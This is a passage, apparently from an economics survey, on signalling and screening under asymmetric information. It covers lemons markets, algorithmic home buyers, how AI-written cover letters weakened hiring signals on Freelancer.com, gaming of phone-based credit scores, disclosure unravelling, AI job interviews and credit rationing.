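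Suppose good assets are worth $10,000 to buyers and $9,000 to their owners, and bad assets are worth $5,000 and $2,000. If half the assets entering the market are good, the average one is worth $7,500 to a buyer, which is less than the owner of a good one would accept. Yet when traders lose almost nothing by waiting between meetings, Hämäläinen's results imply an equilibrium that captures nearly all the surplus. Buyers offer $9,000 after very strong evidence of quality and about $4,000 otherwise. Owners of bad assets accept the lower price because a mistaken offer of $9,000 would take too long to arrive. Owners of good assets wait for $9,000 because they get such offers much sooner.

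An efficient equilibrium exists if bad assets create at least as much surplus as good ones, or if buyers value the average asset enough for all assets to sell at a common price. The example meets the first condition, but it also has an inefficient equilibrium, in which buyers demand such strong evidence that good assets sell too slowly. If neither condition holds, the market has no steady equilibrium when waiting costs are tiny. When waiting is costly, tests can delay sales that would otherwise have happened immediately, because a buyer who sees a very poor result won't pay the common price.

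Unlike Akkar's growers, Hämäläinen's buyers never destroy value by purchasing a bad asset. If the average asset is worth too little for everything to sell at one price, they also need stronger evidence as waiting becomes less burdensome, because sellers of bad assets would otherwise hold out for a buyer whose test made a mistake.

*The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) models one seller and one buyer, who may value the same quality differently. If only the seller has information about quality, and tastes and quality vary in fairly regular ways, every equilibrium captures at least *p*²/(4*e*) of the possible surplus, where *p* is the probability that the seller receives the worst possible news and *e* is about 2.718. If *p* is one half, the guaranteed share is about 2.3 per cent.

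When the buyer has a test too, the guarantee also depends on how often the test gives its most favourable result. If this happens only one time in ten, whatever the seller knows, the guaranteed share falls to about 0.23 per cent. A more detailed test may give that result less often, which would weaken the guarantee but not necessarily reduce the actual surplus, because the guarantee is only a minimum.

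The actual outcome can still be close to the minimum. In one of their examples, the seller learns only whether an item's quality is below some threshold. If the worst tenth of items fall below it, there is an equilibrium in which buyers assume that any item offered for sale is one of them. The other sellers then keep their items, and the market captures less than 1 per cent of the possible surplus. The same market also has much better equilibria.

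### Companies that buy homes by algorithm

Akkar uses housing as an example of a market where buyers can't easily see earlier refusals, because owners can make a long-listed home look new by relisting it. Housing also provides some evidence on what happens when buyers rely on algorithms. Companies called iBuyers use algorithms to make owners quick offers, then resell the homes.

*Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that a simple formula based on a home's characteristics explained iBuyers' prices well. The companies sold homes quickly and earned a spread of about 5 per cent between the buying and selling prices. They chose areas where homes sell easily and automated valuations are fairly accurate. According to Stanford's business school, the data covered 2013 to 2018, so they are a poor guide to how well current algorithms value homes.

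Small errors matter because owners know things that the algorithm misses. Suppose the algorithm values two homes at $300,000 each, and the company offers $285,000 for either. One has damp and is worth $285,000, while the other has an unusually good layout and is worth $315,000. The first owner would get the home's full value without waiting for a buyer, but the second would give up $30,000 for a quick sale. If only the first owner accepts, the company has no spread left to cover its costs, even though its valuations are right on average.

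A co-author of the study wrote in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5 per cent can attract enough problematic or overpriced homes to make iBuyers' market share collapse. The study used a model fitted to the market to explore the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

The property company Zillow closed its home-buying business in 2021, less than a year after the first version of the study appeared. The closure fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because a company that misjudges where prices are heading can lose money even on homes it picks at random. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed volatility.

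Akkar also cites a 2024 study by Raymond as finding that algorithmic investors in housing analyse and carry out trades faster than traditional ones. Speed helps an owner who needs to move, but it leaves less time to discover what is missing from the data.

Neither the iBuyer study nor Zillow's exit directly tests Akkar's mechanism, because the iBuyers' problem was that owners knew more about their homes, while Akkar's buyers don't know what other buyers found. An algorithmic buyer could face both problems if it makes offers on homes that several competitors have already inspected and refused.

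In a later version of their study, Buchak and colleagues used their model to compare homes with other durable goods. Cars are more alike than homes, easier to price and easier to move to buyers, which may explain why dealers have historically handled a larger share of car sales than of home sales.

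## Can personal data serve as an honest signal?

The screening examples so far took the data as given, but people who know that an algorithm is assessing them can change the data it uses. Many statistical models depend on big-data signalling, in which people convey their quality through recorded behaviour or shared data, whether or not the data were created for that purpose. Such data include work samples that freelancers post to impress clients, and records of the calls and messages that phone owners make without thinking about the record.

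### Why a signal has to cost some people more

Schooling worked as a signal in Spence's model because it was more costly for less productive workers. If it had been equally costly for everyone, it would not have distinguished them. The same condition applies to a portfolio. Suppose clients pay a translator $1,000 more for a project if they believe the translator is able. Each sample translation that a translator posts takes effort worth $100 to a less able translator and $50 to an able one. Ten samples prove ability, because the effort would cancel out a less able translator's entire $1,000 gain, while an able translator would still come out $500 ahead.

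Now suppose new software halves the cost of producing a sample for everyone. Less able translators could post ten samples for $500, so posting ten would no longer show that a translator is able. Able translators would have to post 20, and would still spend $500. If the software cut costs by 99 per cent, they would have to post 1,000 samples and save nothing.

| Effect of the software | Cost per sample, less able | Cost per sample, able | Samples needed | Able translator spends |
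|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | $100 | $50 | 10 | $500 |
| Halves everyone's cost | $50 | $25 | 20 | $500 |
| Saves everyone $40 a sample | $60 | $10 | 17 | $170 |
| Helps the less able more | $25 | $15 | 40 | $600 |
| Makes costs equal | $20 | $20 | None is enough | Signal fails |

Apart from rounding, able translators spend $1,000 times the ratio of their cost to less able translators' cost, so software makes it cheaper to prove ability only if it lowers that ratio.

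If samples cost nothing, requiring more of them would not deter less able translators, so clients would learn nothing from them. In practice the signal fails before the cost falls to zero, because clients will not read 1,000 samples. If they read at most 30, the signal stops working once each sample costs a less able translator less than about $33.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, assumed that AI saves more effort for less able people than for more able ones, and found that AI can lower welfare even when everyone's ability is still revealed. With the table's $25 and $15 costs, for example, AI cuts an able translator's cost per sample from $50 to $15, but the number of samples rises so much that the total cost increases by $100.

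How AI companies charge also affects what clients learn. Suppose $5 of each of those costs is for computing and the rest is the translator's editing time. If the provider instead charges $200 for unlimited use, less able translators subscribe once they need three samples, while able ones work by hand until they need five. A fourth sample then costs a less able translator $20 and an able one $50, so a slightly bigger portfolio is no evidence of ability.

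If nine in ten translators are able, all translators, able or not, may provide three samples and earn the average premium of $900. To stand out, an able translator would need eight samples, which would cost $130 more than three but raise the premium by only $100. Vaccari found that competition between providers with the same technology eliminates the subscription fee and makes ability visible again, but the cost of developing the technology may leave only one provider in the market.

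Evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, avoids much of this. In Vaccari's model, able people who want to stand out use such evidence first and add written work only if employers cannot offer long enough trials.

In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) modeled early-career work that both signals ability and builds skill. Workers can buy AI output that employers cannot distinguish from the workers' own. When less able workers buy it, they raise the standard that others must meet, so the most able work harder than before unless AI is very cheap. As the price of AI approaches zero, workers stop making any effort and no longer benefit from proving their ability. Cheap enough AI can leave workers better off, even though they learn less on the job, but only if the output is valuable in itself. Students, for example, gain nothing from a flood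 of AI-written essays.

### When AI helps able people more

Some people also get more out of AI than others. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models pitches such as cover letters and business plans. In the model, a pitch's quality depends on the sender's expertise, effort and luck, and on how much AI helps that sender if it is available. Evaluators know whether senders had access to AI, but not how much it helped each of them.

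How AI affects evaluators' mistakes depends on how the boost it gives to pitches correlates with expertise. In a case that Cowgill and colleagues plotted, expertise and luck have the same variance and the AI boost has twice that variance. Their equations imply that without AI, the quality of the pitch explains half the variation in expertise. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, that share falls to a quarter, because a good pitch may now reflect only skill at using AI. Pitches are as informative as they were without AI when the correlation is about 0.44, and above that AI makes experts easier to recognise.

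In theory, a strongly negative correlation could also be useful. If AI helped novices so much that they wrote better pitches than experts, evaluators could treat a polished pitch as a sign of inexperience.

In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues tested the model with 343 people who wrote pitches for jobs or start-ups, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Each wrote about one field in which they had experience and one in which they had none. Another 801 people, who knew which pitches came from writers with access to ChatGPT, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. ChatGPT raised the average quality of the pitches but made them more alike, and screening errors rose by 4 to 9 per cent.

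The covariance between expertise and the boost from ChatGPT was slightly negative overall. It was clearly negative for senders from English-speaking countries and clearly positive for the others, perhaps because people with weaker English need to know a field's vocabulary to use ChatGPT well. Evaluators appeared to make smaller errors about this second group when ChatGPT was available. These effects may differ in size in real hiring, since the participants were paid volunteers from an online research platform and the "experts" only had some experience in the field. But the opposite signs support the model's main point that the same tool can make one group harder to judge and another easier.

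Task design can influence the correlation. In a podcast with Benzell and Fradkin, also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill suggested that AI often helps weaker people more because many tests have a maximum score that strong candidates already nearly reach. A task with more room at the top might let experts use AI to pull ahead. Cover letters seem to offer little such room. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that on one freelancing platform, the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and hearing back from the employer fell by about half after an AI writing tool arrived.

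### Data that people leave behind

People usually have no reason to falsify data that nobody uses to judge them. If car buyers ignored mileage, for example, a seller would gain nothing by winding back the odometer. But if buyers pay 5 cents less for every recorded mile, taking off 40,000 miles adds $2,000 to the price.

Gans argued in his reply in Cato Unbound that even if every car sent its readings to a public database, basing prices on them would create a large incentive to hack odometers. Penalties for tampering would therefore still matter, because they give buyers some recourse and help honest sellers of good cars get a better price.

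If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, a buyer or lender could subtract it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies what happens when people differ both in their natural behaviour, or what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their ability to game the measure. A high score can then come from either trait. As the stakes rise, the score reveals more about who is good at gaming and less about natural behaviour. Spence's model avoids this problem because his workers differ in only one way, so those who find schooling easier are always more productive.

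Sharing a score more widely can therefore make it less useful. If landlords start checking a score that only lenders used before, people have more reason to improve it artificially, and lenders may learn less from it.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) examines how much weight a decision-maker should put on data that people can manipulate. Suppose a lender wants to know how regularly applicants would top up their phones if no one were watching. Applicants exaggerate in proportion to their ability to game the data and to the weight the lender puts on top-ups. This ability is unrelated to their natural behaviour and varies as much across applicants. If nobody gamed the data, the right weight would be 1. The table gives the average squared error for each weight, assuming the lender corrects for the average amount of gaming.

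| Weight on the data | How the lender chooses it | Error, compared with ignoring the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses data from before anyone gamed them | 100% |
| 0.68 | Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 32% |
| 0.59 | Allows for its own effect on gaming | 29% |

The first lender does no better than one with no data. If it re-estimates the weight after each round of gaming, the weight moves from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually settles near 0.68. That weight is the best one for the data people produce in response to it. A slightly lower weight uses those data a little less well, but it also gives people less reason to exaggerate, and the improvement in the data more than makes up for the loss.

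The lender would find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59, because people would exaggerate so much less that the new data would justify a weight of about 0.74. Frankel and Kartik noted that underusing its data puts a bank at a disadvantage in a competitive market, so competition should lead to something like the 0.68 outcome. A government rule could improve accuracy by making every lender put less weight on data that people can game.

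### Testing a score that allows for gaming

Many lenders in Kenya calculate credit scores from how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that resembled these lenders' apps and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app paid small rewards instead.

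Researchers first recorded how people normally used their phones. In later weeks, an app offered randomly chosen participants money to change one kind of behaviour, such as sending more texts, to show how easy each kind was to manipulate. Each extra US cent offered per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. An extra cent for each person called during working hours increased the number of people called by only about 0.5. People also found it harder to alter incoming calls and texts than outgoing ones, and harder to alter complex measures, such as how much their call lengths varied, than simple averages.

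People differed in gaming ability, as Frankel and Kartik's model assumes. Someone at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

Björkegren and colleagues used these estimates to build an adjusted algorithm that put less weight on behaviour that was easy to fake. They then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, roughly $10, if the app guessed that they belonged to a certain group, such as high earners. When participants could see the rule, the standard algorithm's performance fell by an average of 23 per cent, and the adjusted algorithm's fell by about 8 per cent. Because manipulation still reduced performance, the title of a later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), is more accurate than "manipulation-proof".

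The experiment is good evidence that accounting for gaming can help, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for lending. Normal phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income, so there was little accuracy to lose to gaming. Real borrowers may also have more money at stake and more time to find ways to game the system.

The more common defence is to keep the rule secret and retrain the model as behaviour changes. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how this can go wrong, retraining on all past data took over a thousand rounds to get close to a stable rule, and retraining on only the latest data never reached one.

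Loan officers, as well as applicants, can game a score. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a lender that based its decisions on a score and rewarded its loan officers for volume. Officers re-entered applications until they passed the cut-off, and the loans that took more attempts were more likely to default.

Deliberate efforts to improve a record can be informative, however, if they are easier for the people a lender wants as borrowers. Burke, Mihaly and Jamison (2019), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, studied a loan that people take out mainly to build a credit history. It did not raise the average borrower's credit score, but it gave lenders useful information. Taking out the loan is more like getting schooling in Spence's model than winding back an odometer, because the borrower has to make the payments.

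### Choosing whether to share

Third, people may let others see data they cannot easily fake. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that under certain conditions nearly everyone will share such data, because others treat silence as bad news. This is similar to Stiglitz's argument about workers who get certified, except that here the proof already exists and costs nothing to show.

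Suppose there are five equally common kinds of tenant, who cost a landlord an average of $0, $200, $400, $600 or $800 a year in missed rent. Competing landlords add the expected cost to the rent. Every tenant has a bank record that proves which kind they are.

1. If nobody shares their record, everyone pays the average of $400 extra.
2. The $0 tenants share theirs and pay nothing extra. The average cost of the silent tenants rises to $500.
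3. The $200 tenants now save $300 by sharing, so they do too, and the average rises to $600.
4. The $400 tenants share next, followed by the $600 tenants. Landlords conclude that anyone still silent is an $800 tenant.

Economists call this unravelling. Landlords get full information without any law or algorithm to extract it, but sharing is barely voluntary. The $600 tenants would have paid $400 if nobody had shared, and they share only to avoid paying $800. Insurers that offer discounts to drivers who accept monitoring set off a similar process.

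Unravelling stops early if sharing is costly. If sharing takes $150 worth of time and fees, the $600 tenants no longer share, because it would lower their extra rent by only $100, from $700 (the average for the two worst kinds) to $600. The three best kinds still share, so a small cost hides only the differences among the worst kinds.

Inattention has a similar effect. Suppose half of landlords don't think about why a record is missing and charge silent tenants the overall average of $400. The other half charge them $700. A silent tenant then pays $550 on average, so the $600 tenants prefer to stay silent. The inattentive landlords lose an average of $300 on each silent tenant, which gives them a reason to learn. People who rarely make a particular kind of deal may get fewer chances to learn.

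Silence is also weaker evidence if some people have innocent reasons for it. A tenant who has just moved to the country may have no bank record, and others may dislike being watched. Suppose 40 per cent of each kind of tenant refuse to share on principle. The remaining $600 and $800 tenants then gain by staying silent too, and everyone who stays silent pays about $513. Refusing costs a $0 tenant $513 a year but saves an $800 tenant $287.

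Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, measured this distaste separately from the fear of what data might reveal. Participants in the experiment answered questions and then decided whether to share their answers with a company, so Lin could also see the answers of those who refused. The experiment varied how much money depended on what the answers revealed and how much participants would be paid for sharing them.

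On average, participants valued privacy for its own sake at only $0.14 to $2.37 per item of personal information, but some valued it much more. A company would have had to pay up to $29.72 a person to get a representative set of demographic profiles.

The theory predicts that people who stand to lose from sharing their data are more likely to withhold it. This held for purchase plans but not for income. People who stood to gain from revealing their income were more likely to withhold it, because they also tended to care more about privacy. Lin calculated that knowing who had refused to share would improve a company's price targeting only slightly, because the people who refused differed so much from one another.

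Unravelling also requires that people can decide whether to share their own data. Often a company holds the data and has its own reasons to keep them private. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad (2025), in *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets*, found that the sharing of data on how much American credit-card customers actually pay fell by 53 percentage points between 2013 and 2022. Lenders had been giving these data to credit reporting agencies, but began withholding them because a new way of analysing them helped rivals predict which customers would be most profitable. Other lenders could not tell from the missing records whether a particular customer was a good risk.

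## Has AI made it easier or harder for employers to find good workers?

Applicants use AI to write cover letters and proposals, and employers use it to interview, test and rank applicants. A good letter or proposal signalled a strong applicant only while weaker applicants needed more effort to write one. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys in which the share of American organisations using AI for human-resources tasks rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025.

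### What a good proposal was worth

Employers on Freelancer.com post small jobs, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. During that period, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the platform added its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

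Galdin and Silbert measured how well workers tailored their proposals by having a language model grade them on nine questions. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood its goal. The other four covered general qualities such as relevant experience and clear English. The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal got no points for them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. Scores ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

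Effort was measured as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. The same worker tended to score higher on applications that took longer, and hired workers who had spent longer applying were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In that period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation (about three points) higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was about $149. Employers paid for tailoring, but the data don't show that they paid for the general qualities. This fits Spence's theory, because a worker can reuse a well-written text for every job, while tailoring takes new effort each time.

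| | Before ChatGPT | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut worth as much as a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

The $15 falls to $11 after allowing for whether the worker used the platform's AI tool. Proposal scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about the worker from the differences. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 points, and among these, the ones that took longer scored lower. Effort still predicted a five-star rating about as well as before, but employers cannot see effort and could no longer infer it from proposals.

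The ratings cover only workers who got the job, and employers may have hired those with weak proposals because they had other strengths. The later period includes only 1,659 hired workers, but the estimate is still precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

### A simulated market without proposals

ChatGPT may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how productive workers were. To isolate the loss of the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the proposals from it:

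1. They used actual hiring decisions to estimate a worker's chance of winning a job at each combination of price and effort.
2. They assumed that workers chose the best combination for themselves, and worked out what ability and what cost of doing the job would explain each choice. In the model, effort costs able workers less.
3. They estimated how much employers would pay for ability, given what prices and proposals revealed about it.
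4. They removed the proposals, let workers choose new prices, and calculated whom employers would hire.

According to the model, employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. The other information they could see, including a worker's country and reputation on the platform, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. Without proposals, employers therefore had little information besides price to help them choose.

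In the simulated market, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent and hires per job by 1.5 per cent. Workers' surplus fell by 4 per cent, employers' surplus rose by less than 1 per cent, and total surplus fell by 1 per cent.

The loss of surplus is small compared with the change in who gets hired, partly because less able workers tend to have lower costs. Suppose an able coder's work is worth $200 to a client and costs the coder $110 in time and forgone work, while a less able coder's work is worth $150 and costs $65. Hiring the less able coder reduces the surplus, which is the value of the work minus its cost, from $90 to $85. Workers also save the time they used to spend on proposals.

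These figures come from a simulation, not from hiring data after ChatGPT. The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. Its measure of ability is also inferred from the effort people put into proposals, not from a direct test of their coding. The total loss could be larger in the long run, because the same workers keep applying in the simulation, while in practice able coders might leave a platform that no longer rewards their ability, as the owners of good cars leave Akerlof's market.

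### Relying more on work histories

*Signaling in the Age of AI* examines more than 5 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs on the same platform over a shorter period, eight months in 2023. It measures how well a cover letter is tailored to a job post by the overlap in important words between them. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the platform's AI tool, so the study could compare them with workers who had no access.

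Using the tool raised the tailoring of cover letters by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had written less tailored letters gained more from access, which narrowed the differences between applicants. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and hearing back from an employer weakened by about half, and tailoring no longer predicted offers.

The link between tailoring a letter and hearing back also weakened for letters written without the platform's tool, by 36 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for letters written with it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and some workers who hadn't may have used ChatGPT. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the tool arrived reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while other employers reduced it by just over a quarter.

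Employers relied more on reputation instead. The link between a worker's reputation and hearing back from an employer grew 22 per cent stronger, but the link between reputation and offers did not change noticeably. The study found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to interviews, hires or completed work. This is compatible with the small loss of surplus in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. However, completion is a crude measure of quality, because a client may accept mediocre work. The study also covers only the first months after the tool arrived, in a market where employers can easily see past reviews.

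Employers may still be able to learn something about an applicant from a letter written with AI. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of these letters within a minute of opening the tool. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is large relative to the average chance of 0.44 per cent. But workers may spend longer on the jobs that suit them best, so the extra editing may not have caused the offers.

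Two field experiments outside the platform found a different pattern. *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get applicants more interviews. The models mostly improved standardised passages, which matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people. The study concludes that language models make letters less informative and may worsen matching, though it estimates the effect on matching using an economic model.

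Applicants can get help with their writing without hiding their ability. *Signaling in the Age of AI* cites an earlier experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in which software that corrected the writing in résumés helped people get hired without making employers less satisfied. The software did not generate the text. It may have removed errors that distracted employers from applicants' skills.

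If employers stop trusting letters, people with short work histories have the most to lose. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer who sees each applicant's credentials and work history but has to infer other qualities from application materials. Applicants differ in how easily they can polish these materials, a skill unrelated to the job. As these differences grow, the best hiring rule approaches one that ignores the materials and considers only credentials and work history.

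When the differences are large but still limited, Qian and Yu recommend accepting applicants with strong records without asking for anything extra, and letting some of the others qualify by submitting especially good materials. But an employer may instead demand elaborate applications from everyone, even when these no longer affect whom it hires, because the applicants do the extra work.

### Interviews conducted by AI

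Employers can also use AI to collect new information. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. The company received about 70,000 applications, and they randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

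According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, 9.73 per cent of applicants interviewed by AI received a job offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by people. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month. Most recruiters at the company studied had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews.

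Most of that increase came from the extra offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were only about 6 per cent more likely to start and 6 per cent more likely to stay for a month. This comparison is a better guide to the quality of the selection than the overall increase. Slightly fewer of the new hires dropped out, whereas more should have done so if the AI had merely made weak applicants look good. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, points out that the productivity records do not cover everyone hired, and that the experiment involved one provider and one type of job.

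The AI covered more of the required topics on average, and Jabarian and Henkel found that its interviews brought out more information relevant to hiring. When the AI had conducted the interview, recruiters also gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test, so some of the improvement may have come from greater reliance on the test.

The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7 per cent. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the experiment, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company, which had no role in the analysis.

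When applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78 per cent picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Employers can therefore learn about applicants' ability from their choice, much as insurers learn about customers' risk from the policies they pick. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Reshidi in which a company that ignores the choice hires more people, including more poor matches, because applicants pick the interviewer who makes them look better. If the company takes the choice into account, its hires improve, but less able applicants do worse than if it had assigned interviewers at random.

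### Tests and the recruiters who overrule them

Evidence that tests can outperform recruiters predates generative AI. In a 2018 study of 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who overruled a job test more often tended to end up with workers who left sooner. If these managers had been acting on useful information that the test missed, such as how an applicant behaved in person, their workers should have stayed at least as long. The result suggests that many exceptions reflected bias or mistakes.

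An algorithm trained on past hires learns little about kinds of people the employer rarely interviews. Suppose 22 per cent of 500 past interviewees from one university were good enough to hire, and one of five from another. A standard algorithm prefers the first university, so the employer may never find out whether the second is better. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman built a résumé-screening algorithm that gives extra credit to applicants whose prospects are uncertain, because interviewing them improves later decisions.

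In a simulation using a large company's past applications, this algorithm selected a more diverse group than recruiters had, and the people it selected were more likely to be hired if interviewed. A standard algorithm also improved the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The simulation measured quality by whether the company would hire someone, not by how well they later worked.

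Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, followed applicants after the interview. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and received about 3,300 applications. Many applicants got a one-way interview, recording answers to set questions without an interviewer. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same interviews. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' scores, or measures based on résumés, at predicting whether applicants had found jobs a year later and how senior those jobs were.

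Avery and colleagues found several possible reasons. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, their view of the first answer influenced how they scored the rest, and they gave too many people similar scores. The AI also scored women and members of underrepresented minorities higher than recruiters did. But the AI's scores predicted success in the job market generally, and an applicant's success elsewhere doesn't show how well they would have done the advertised job.

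The one-way interviews also drove applicants away. The results imply that about 85 per cent of applicants continued when there was no interview, 68 per cent when there was a live online interview with a person, and only 40 per cent when there was a one-way interview. The figure for live interviews is less certain because that group had only 94 applicants. The most qualified applicants were among those put off, and women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a one-way interview. In a separate survey experiment, people thought one-way interviews were less fair and that employers invited more competitors to them.

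So an employer could judge its remaining applicants more accurately and still make worse hires. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are excellent. If half of those 20 refuse the interview, even a perfect test can find only ten. That is enough for an employer with one vacancy, but an employer with 15 would have to fill the other five with weaker applicants or leave them empty.

Dropping out can also be informative. *Better Together* (2025) distinguishes between what recruiters learn from an AI interview itself and what they learn from an applicant completing it, which may show greater interest in the job. In one of its experiments, 1,108 of 4,323 invited applicants finished the interview. Losing the others would help an employer if they were mostly less interested, but not if they were good applicants with several other options.

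### Whether tests can replace written applications

Large employers with many similar vacancies have probably gained more information from machine tests than they lost as cover letters became less informative. On Freelancer.com, where researchers measured that loss most directly, employers turned to work histories instead. No study has followed the same employers while letters lost their value and tests replaced them, so the comparison relies on evidence from different markets.

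A useful test may need data from an employer's own workers, which is an obstacle for small employers. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studied a hiring platform used by three large employers in Mexico: a consumer-goods company, a coffee chain and a clothing retailer. New workers answered 42 questions about traits such as following rules and controlling emotions. The platform then trained a separate model for each employer to predict who would stay beyond 90 days.

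Given one worker who stayed and one who left, each model ranked the stayer higher at least 85 per cent of the time at its own company, but did no better than chance at the others. A company that hires one web designer a year could not train such a model, and another company's model might be useless to it.

Because of this difference between companies, better tests could also help more workers stay in their jobs, rather than only change who gets which job. Stiglitz and Kosenko's doubts about the value of screening apply when workers differ little in what they are relatively good at. Alidaee and colleagues used the models to estimate what would have happened if each of about 172,000 applications had gone to the company where the applicant was most likely to stay. The predicted chance of staying rose by 27 percentage points for applicants with the highest trait scores and by 16 points for those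 with the lowest. After adjusting for some companies keeping workers longer in general, the gains were about 20 and 14 points.

These gains are predictions, and nobody moved the applicants. The models were also trained on people who already had the job and had less reason to exaggerate. An applicant who wants the job can say they find instructions easy to follow even if they don't. The study doesn't report how long people stayed once the companies started using the scores to hire, so it cannot show whether the predictions remained accurate when people had more reason to exaggerate.

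AI can help applicants with tests as well as letters. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) presents a model in which a test of routine tasks stops distinguishing applicants once AI can do those tasks. Employers can tell applicants apart again by adding work that depends more on the applicant's own creativity, but they would have to keep changing the test as AI improves.

Computer scientists have found that language models tend to favour text they generated themselves, which could create another problem for employers who use AI to read applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examined this bias using 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. The models compared résumés they had written with equivalent ones by people or other models. If an employer's software has this bias, an applicant can gain an advantage by guessing which model the employer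 uses, and a high score is a weaker sign of ability.

The rise in applications makes all of this harder. On Freelancer.com, the average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Bagga and Mann (2026) argue in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* that when technology makes applying easier, companies become more selective and keep vacancies open longer. Their model helps explain why the American labour market has matched people with jobs more slowly since the 1990s, even though contacting employers has become easier. The longer search may produce better hires.

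In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends that employers observe work directly, either through live tests for more valuable jobs or by hiring someone for the first 10 per cent of a project before offering the rest. A trial costs more than reading a letter, so an employer with 63 applicants still has to decide who gets one. If it chooses by work history, newcomers may never get the chance to prove themselves. Qian and Yu cite a 2026 model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a fairly cheap test between the application and the full assessment gives inexperienced applicants another way to show their ability.

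## Has machine credit scoring improved lending?

Lenders have used statistical scores for decades, so credit has a longer record of machine screening than most markets. Scores have clearly helped lenders predict who will repay. The effects on borrowers are mixed, because a lender can respond to a better prediction by offering a larger loan, raising the price or refusing the application. A lender with better data can also leave its rivals with riskier borrowers.

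### Why lenders refuse people who offer to pay more

When demand for a good exceeds supply, the price normally rises until the two match. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) explained in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* why interest rates may not rise enough to match the demand for loans with the supply. A higher rate deters safe borrowers first, because they expect to pay it. Risky borrowers mind less, because they may never repay.

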